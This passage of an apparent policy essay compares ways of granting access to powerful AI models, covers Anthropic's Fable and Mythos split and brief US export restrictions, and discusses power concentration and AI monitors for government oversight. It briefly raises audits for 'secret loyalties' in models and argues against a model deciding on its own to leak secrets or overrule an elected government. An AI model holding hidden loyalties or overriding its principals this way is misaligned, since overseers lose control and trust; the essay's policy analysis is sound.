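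| Arrangement | Who can use the model's full abilities | Effect on weak actors | Effect on powerful actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Anyone with the necessary computers | No lasting restriction | No monopoly, but governments can use the model unobserved |
| Public access with safeguards | The developer, and users who get round the safeguards | Blocks many dangerous requests | The developer can cut off an agency if it notices abuse |
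| Trusted access | Approved organisations | Excludes most of them | Depends on who chooses the organisations and who checks them |
| Internal use only | The developer, and perhaps its government | Excludes everyone except thieves | Few outsiders can check what the holder does |

#### Fable and Mythos

Anthropic offers both public and trusted access. Its *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5* (June 2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Mythos has safeguards lifted in some areas for a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. According to Forrester, Fable can pass questions about hacking, biology and chemistry to an older, less capable model, which Anthropic says happens in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the company kept the split for version 5.1.

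This arrangement gives software makers and other defenders a head start over criminals, while millions of people can still use the model for most purposes. But Forrester lists the US government among the users of Mythos 5, and the spyware trade also relied on the assumption that governments were the safest customers. The comparison isn't exact, because the lifted safeguards concern hacking and biology, and Anthropic has separately refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans. Still, screening users by identity and qualifications does little to stop a government agency that passes the screening and then abuses its access.

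Governments can also decide who else gets access. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted exports of both models. According to fdaudens, Anthropic had to keep foreign nationals from using them and temporarily suspended them for everyone. The department lifted the restriction on 30 June. AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's account of the terms, under which Anthropic agreed to work with the government on future releases and to report malicious activity. Also in June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI warned that this shouldn't become normal, and released the model more widely in July.

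These restrictions were brief, and officials had a plausible reason to worry about hacking. But the restrictions show that a government can cut off users' access to a closed model almost overnight. A government that wanted to keep AI from its critics could use the same power. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that such controls could consolidate power in a few companies and agencies and divert money from repairing the weak systems that make attacks possible.

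The controls also miss some of the models that are hardest to supervise. The Next Web reports that the US government's voluntary review of cyber risks covers certain closed models but not open ones. Lawfare has published a call for standard ways to evaluate open models in particular, and for more technical staff in government. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) goes further, proposing that developers be allowed to publish a model's parameters only when credible evidence shows that they can manage the risks. Checking this before release would make most sense, since nobody can recall the copies afterwards. However, a developer in a country without such a rule could still publish a similar model.

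#### Models kept for internal use

A developer that keeps its strongest model to itself leaves both criminals and defenders with less to work with, and gains an advantage that outsiders may not know about. Hadshar worries particularly about a developer whose AI speeds up its own AI research, because its lead could grow quickly. A model kept internal can still harm outsiders, as the Hugging Face break-in shows.

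Hadshar recommends that companies disclose what their AI systems can do and how they use them, and that whistleblowers get stronger protection. An outside auditor could also look for secret loyalties. These measures wouldn't require a company to release the model, so they could reduce the danger from the company's leaders without giving criminals anything new.

Government oversight that makes it harder for the chief executive of such a company to seize power may make it easier for a president to do so. In the interview with Qureshi, Hadshar was sceptical of merging all advanced AI development into one project. She was more enthusiastic about having an international body contract with several competing developers, a model based on Intelsat, the international organisation that ran the first global satellite network. Competition would leave customers with alternatives, but it could also keep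 developers under pressure to cut corners on safety.

#### Limits on government use

A company can write limits into its contract with a government, but it must then check whether the government obeys them. Checking is hardest in secret work, where the company may not see the government's requests. Barak expects strong pressure to give military and intelligence agencies models with fewer refusals, because they will want systems that follow clear and predictable rules.

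Barak doesn't think a well-behaved model would solve this. A human analyst can go home, read the news and realise that an assignment is part of an illegal plot, but a model on a classified network may know only what its users tell it. He also doesn't want AI systems to decide when to leak secrets, even though he thinks Edward Snowden's leaks improved civil liberties in the United States. He considers it undemocratic for a company to build a model that could overrule an elected government in this way.

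Barak would use AI to check the government instead. An AI monitor could read far more records than a human inspector, so officials couldn't hide an abuse among them. Inspectors could also erase the monitor's memory afterwards, which might make agencies more willing to show it secret files. AI could check spyware operators in the same way if the law made them log what they did, as Hinako Sugiyama has proposed for the police.

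For this to work, legislatures, courts and other overseers need capable AI of their own, and Barak thinks the press and ordinary citizens should have it too. He observes that American legislators and judges have adopted AI much more slowly than the executive branch they are supposed to check. Overseers also need the legal power to demand records. In Greece, prosecutors closed the Predator case without establishing who had ordered the spying. A better model wouldn't have helped them read logs that the intelligence service withheld.
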